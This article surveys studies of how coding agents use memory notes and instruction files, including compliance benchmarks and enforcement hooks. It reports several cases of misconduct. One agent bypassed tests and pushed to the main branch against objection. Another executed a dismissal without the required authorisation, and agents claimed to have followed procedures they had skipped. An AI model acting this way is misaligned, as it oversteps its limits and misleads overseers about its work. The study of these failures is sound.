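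That third run still cleared all 183 levels, the most of any run, so the repeated error wasted some actions but lost no levels. The better repair doesn't seem to depend on code either, because an agent could write a note to test the direction at the start of every level. None of the agents wrote such a note, and they instead recorded the direction under each level as a plain fact.

The study doesn't measure how much executable memory improves results. Its seven runs differ in model, prompt and other settings, and none repeats the task with prose memory alone. The scoring also encourages checking, because only moves in the game count against the agent, so it can run scripts on the log without hurting its score. An agent doing paid work would have to weigh the cost of each check.

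### A bug that returned after each repair

Tests in ordinary software do a similar job, as one of the failures in Meiklejohn's account of building an app with Claude illustrates. A background program was supposed to mark each concert as live when it started:

1. The program expected a date such as "2026-03-21", but the database driver returned "2026-03-21T00:00:00Z". The program failed to read it, logged an error and carried on. It did nothing useful for 24 hours, until an emergency fix made the database send the date as plain text.
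2. The next day, Claude wrote a companion program to mark concerts as finished. It copied the original mistake into the new program and undid the emergency fix in the old one.
3. A repair to both programs followed eight minutes later. It changed how they read dates, but a leftover piece of the emergency fix in the first program was incompatible with the change. Meiklejohn later noticed that no concert had gone live automatically for two days.
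4. The last repair removed the leftover code and added four tests. Each puts a concert into a real database, runs one of the programs and checks whether the concert's status changes.

Meiklejohn says this bug happened five times, though he calls the last occurrence the fourth. The sequence of events makes it less certain that this was a failure to learn from saved lessons, as he describes it. By his account, he added a rule to CLAUDE.md after the third step, when the faulty repair was already in place. The rule was to verify how code behaves when it runs, and it didn't mention dates or the database driver. It came too late to prevent the faulty repair, although an agent following it might have tested the repair and found the problem sooner.

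The later session in which Claude bypassed the automatic tests is better evidence that it failed to use information it had. Meiklejohn objected to that merge, but Claude then pushed another change directly to the main branch. It saved a note against doing so only after he objected again. The first objection was presumably still in its context, so Claude seems to have failed to act on it, though it was a user's remark rather than a stored note.

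Meiklejohn says that Claude's memory had prevented no mistakes. But he had no way to count any mistakes it did prevent, because a user wouldn't notice when a note works.

The four tests seem to have ended the date bug, at least up to the time Meiklejohn wrote. Tests and automatic checks that block an action work whether or not the agent remembers the lesson. But these four tests protect only the two programs, and Meiklejohn says he has no general solution yet.

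### Old notes that stay and good notes that go

Meiklejohn's CLAUDE.md had grown to more than 500 lines, with rules added after successive incidents. Agents seldom shorten such files. In thousands of sessions, theahura never saw one remove anything from its memory. One proposed explanation is that an agent can't tell whether a line in its context reflects a person's decision or a random choice by an earlier session, so it treats every line as intended. Wu and colleagues' agents likewise added corrections to their notes but never deleted the original claims.

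Agents can delete notes, as Sonnet 3.7 did, but they may delete notes they still need. In an earlier public run of *Pokémon Red*, Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to escape from Mt. Moon, which returned it to a nearby Pokémon Center. It then deleted all its notes on the mountain because it mistakenly believed it had made it through, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*.

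Keeping both old and new notes avoids this loss, but the agent may then follow the wrong one. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent on Opus 5 first correctly recorded that the player occupied two cells. It later added a section headed "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION" with an incorrect one-cell model. Eighty actions later, it went back to two cells in a "MAJOR REVISION", although the correct note had been in the file the whole time. Trusting the newest note would have solved the refund tasks, but here the agent would have used the wrong model until the second revision. It recovered because it could compare both models with the log.

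A person can review changes that can't be checked against a log. At theahura's company, agents look through the week's code changes, messages and documents and propose updates to the instructions that other agents use. The harness rejects every proposal unless someone reads and approves it, and the staff approve fewer than 20%. In theahura's view, the rest would have made the agents worse, but nobody tested them, so some may only have been unnecessary.

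## Studies of instruction files in coding agents

Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found that their rules most often concern code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. The harness loads the files automatically, so when an agent breaks a rule in them, a failed search is rarely the cause.

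Instruction files are not always in the agent's context. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. After summarising a long session, it reloads the project's main file but not the ones in subfolders. Developers can log which files it loaded to check whether a rule the agent broke was in its context.

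Developers write many of these files. In other cases, a model writes the file after looking through the code but before attempting any task. Such a file describes the project and contains no lessons from experience, so we can learn little from its success or failure about the quality of an agent's own notes. Results on whether agents obey a rule in their context apply better to an agent's notes, since the model receives the rule as text whoever wrote it.

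### Effects on success and cost

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects that had no instruction file, and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted the tasks without a file and again with one that its own model had generated using the vendor's recommended command. It also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' file.

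| Solved, of 138 tasks (%) | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

The paper's first version, from February, reported that developers' files raised success by 4% on average and model-written ones lowered it by 3%. In the revised version, developers' files raise success on these tasks by about 2.4 points and model-written ones lower it by about 2 points, and neither difference is statistically significant. With the developers' files, 13 more of the 552 attempts succeeded, and Qwen accounted for 11 of those 13.

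The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files raised costs by 20% on the first set of tasks and 23% on the second. Developers' files raised them by about 19% on average, judging by the published costs. Agents spent more partly because they followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. When the researchers removed the advice on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on one set of tasks and 16% on the other, and its success rate did not change significantly.

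Model-written files seem to have added little because they repeated what the agent could read elsewhere. After the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, these files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

In mustaphah's Hacker News thread *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, the user deaux objected that a 4% improvement from a simple text file is "massive". A dependable gain of that size would be, but one of the paper's authors replied that this one wasn't consistent, since Sonnet 4.5 did worse with the developers' files. The revised figures weaken the objection further, though 138 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of 4 points. The same author said that automatic methods of creating "memory" didn't help either in unpublished experiments. That result would be directly relevant to agents' own notes, but it is hard to give it much weight without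 details.

Other users objected to the measure. A team may write the file to make agents follow its conventions, and code can pass every test while breaking all of those conventions.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success, using newer models and 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of its attempts with no file and 56% with the file in its prompt, while Codex succeeded in 59% and 57%, respectively. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents mostly lacked skill rather than information. For example, one agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a request to fail and then retried.

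One project's instruction file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, so the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, the agent partly heeded the warning, and a study that counted only solved tasks would have recorded no effect.

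### Rules kept and broken in real projects

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured compliance directly by turning instructions from real projects into scripts that check whether a code change follows them. They ran the scripts on 6,541 changes made by agents in 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but with a sharp split between those they followed consistently and those they never followed.

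If agents forgot rules at random, we would expect most rules to have middling rates. The split suggests that whether an agent follows a rule depends on something about the rule or the agent. Some of the split may come from small samples, because a rule that applied to only one change must score either 0% or 100%.

Code can also violate a rule without an agent having broken it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined 184 rules about which parts of a project may depend on which others. The code already violated 51 of them on the day they were written, and only four held at first and failed later.

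*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) separates finding a project's policies from obeying them. The best model complied with 63.8% of policies when it had to find them in the project itself, and 71.2% when the researchers collected and supplied them. The average number of violations fell from 7.7 to 6.6. About six in seven violations remained when the agent no longer had to search, which suggests that failing to apply the policies was a larger problem than failing to find them.

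### Changing one feature of the file at a time

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, looked for features of a file that make agents more likely to obey it. The study gave Claude Code one easy rule, to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", and used a program to check each function. Without the rule, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so any comments that appeared with the rule were a response to the file.

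The main tests used Sonnet 4.6 on five programming tasks and varied four features:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60, 65, 68, 64 |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter down, middle, three-quarters down, end | 68, 63, 64, 64, 62 |
| Number of instruction files | One, two, four | 68, 68, 62 |
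| A second file forbids such comments | No, yes | 64, 64 |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. There is fairly strong evidence that length and contradiction made no difference, but position and the number of files could still have had effects of up to about 6 points.

The agent left out the comment in about a third of functions, even though the rule was simple and the harness had loaded it. Compliance depended far more on the task than on the instruction file. It was 84% when the agent built a button and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

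Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, so an agent that started at 70% would fall to about 57% by the eleventh function. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it. The pattern also varied by task, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. In another, compliance in files for page components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, but it stayed high in files for whole pages and layouts, so distance from the instruction can't be the only cause.

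McMillan did not study files that agents write for themselves, but the results suggest that rearranging such notes would do little to help an agent follow a simple rule, and that a reminder during the work might help more.

### Number of rules and length

Anthropic's documentation advises keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files make Claude less likely to follow them. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor McMillan found an effect of length. But McMillan varied the text around one rule, not the number of rules the agent had to apply at once, and none of the files exceeded 500 lines.

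*Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested how many rules a model can follow in an artificial task, where each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested seven models, and all of them applied rules less reliably further into the answer and further down the list of rules. It gives GPT-4o mini a capacity of 36.4 rules, but at 50% correct rather than 95%, so the estimate depends heavily on the test setup. GPT-4o mini is also old and small, and a current coding agent may handle many more rules.

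The number of rules seems to matter less when the list is no longer than a typical set of personal rules. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections users had made in real coding sessions, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing. It then gave six models 19 new tasks in which 29 such preferences applied. The models complied with 32% of the preferences when they saw no rules, 55% when they saw all 29 rules and 54% when they saw only the relevant ones.

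The rules in this experiment come closest to an agent's own lessons because they recorded past mistakes. When Mem0 had to retrieve the corrections, compliance was 42.5%. Retrieval therefore lowered compliance by about 12 points compared with showing every rule, but even when every rule was shown, 45% of the preferences went unmet.

### Long policies and the check that changes nothing

Company handbooks are a harder test than project files. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents 65 office tasks in fields such as finance and medical billing, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agent has to open the handbook, find the rules that apply and follow them through about 30 tool calls. Programs check that the agent did what the handbook requires and nothing it forbids.

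As of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at maximum reasoning had the best result of 30 model configurations, meeting every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. Agents often failed only one requirement. Allowing one failure raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 22% to about 46%.

In one task, the handbook allows an involuntary dismissal only with written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice-president who is not one of them orders a dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the researchers examined, cutting off the employee's access and announcing the departure. In one attempt, it had found the rule and searched for the required authorisation, but when it found none, it followed the vice-president's recent request anyway.

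Panavas and colleagues also give a finance case as an example of an agent ignoring the result of a check. A $7,500 expense needed a manager's approval, but the junior analyst who had spent the money approved it. Opus 4.8 tried to apply the rule and looked up five user profiles to find out who had posted the expense, but it confused the analyst's account with the financial controller's and cleared the expense. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, uses the same case on its website to illustrate a different failure, in which an agent loses track of details over a long task.

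Agents also skipped checks altogether. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a laboratory result that was one day too old. It hadn't opened the file, although the date was in the filename, and it then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. Nearly every failed attempt ended with a similar assurance, so asking an agent is a poor way to find out whether it followed its notes.

Plannotator's *Why AI Agents Ignore Instructions and How to Test Them* points out that the benchmark has no human baseline and no version with a short policy, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length. The benchmark also doesn't load the handbook automatically, as a harness does with CLAUDE.md, although agents in the failed attempts had usually found and quoted the handbook.

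### When a rule conflicts with the request or the code

Agents are most likely to break a rule when obeying it means not doing what the user asked. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Some rules add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed it in 37% of runs unaided and in 77% when the prompt quoted the rule. Other rules require the agent to refuse or hand the work over, and no agent did either unaided. When the prompt quoted the ban on AI contributions, only GPT-5.5 refused, in 10% of runs.

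Agents seldom opened the policy file, so retrieval failures explain part of the unaided result. But most agents still ignored a ban that the prompt quoted, which retrieval failures can't explain.

When the instructions conflict with the code, agents tend to follow the instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions that an agent can check, such as "We use print for progress messages". According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which summarises the experiment, Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4% to 91%.

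Notes that agents write about a codebase contain many such descriptions, so the notes could mislead them in the same way. The agents studied ignored a rule that interfered with the task but followed a false description that didn't. A general tendency to neglect instructions would not explain this difference.

### Rules that a program can enforce

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and its own automatic memory as "context, not enforced configuration". For a rule that must always hold, Anthropic recommends using a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a fixed point. One type of hook runs before each tool action and can block it, regardless of what the model has decided.

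*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a weaker model that read a rule about what it was allowed to build, showed that it understood the rule, and then broke it. The developers then added hooks that block edits to protected files.

In comparisons, agents followed rules more often when the rules were backed by checks than when they were only written as instructions. *ContextCov* (2026) converts the rules in an instruction file into short programs, which developers can review before using them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance with checks, against 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt. In the TellOnce experiment, compliance with preferences rose from 54% to 70% when the relevant rules came with explicit conditions and checks on the agent's work.

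Whether a lesson can become a check depends on whether a program can recognise a violation:

| Lesson | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Don't push directly to the main branch | Block the command, or protect the branch |
| Never edit generated files by hand | Block edits to that folder |
| Use yarn, not npm | Look for the program's name in each command |
| The core code must not import the user interface | Trace the imports after each change |
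| Convert Git's path before using it on Windows | Run a test on Windows |
| Explain the important trade-offs | Have a second model judge the answer |
| Read the design document before choosing an approach | Confirm that the agent opened it, but not that it used it |

The check in the first row would have stopped the push to the main branch that Meiklejohn's agent repeated. Lessons about judgement, such as when to doubt a map or which of two designs will age better, have no clear violation for a program to detect. They have to remain notes, which the agent may overlook.

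Zhou, Guo and colleagues automate this sorting. In their system, a model turns each correction into a program, a set of questions for a second model, or plain guidance. If a correction is too ambiguous, the system leaves it inactive. Before switching on a check, the system tests it on examples that follow the rule, examples that break it, and examples where the rule doesn't apply. With GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, violations on new tasks fell to 39%, compared with 82% for the best competing memory system, and task scores stayed about the same. The corrections came from simulated users.

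Checks can fail too. A hook may watch the wrong folder or never run, and an absence of violations doesn't prove it was working. *Rebuild Dossier* therefore has a hook that writes a small file each time it runs. Plannotator recommends testing every control on one action it should allow and one it should block.

None of these tests shows whether the lesson itself is right. An agent can ignore a mistaken note, but a hook built from the same note will block the correct action every time until someone changes the hook.
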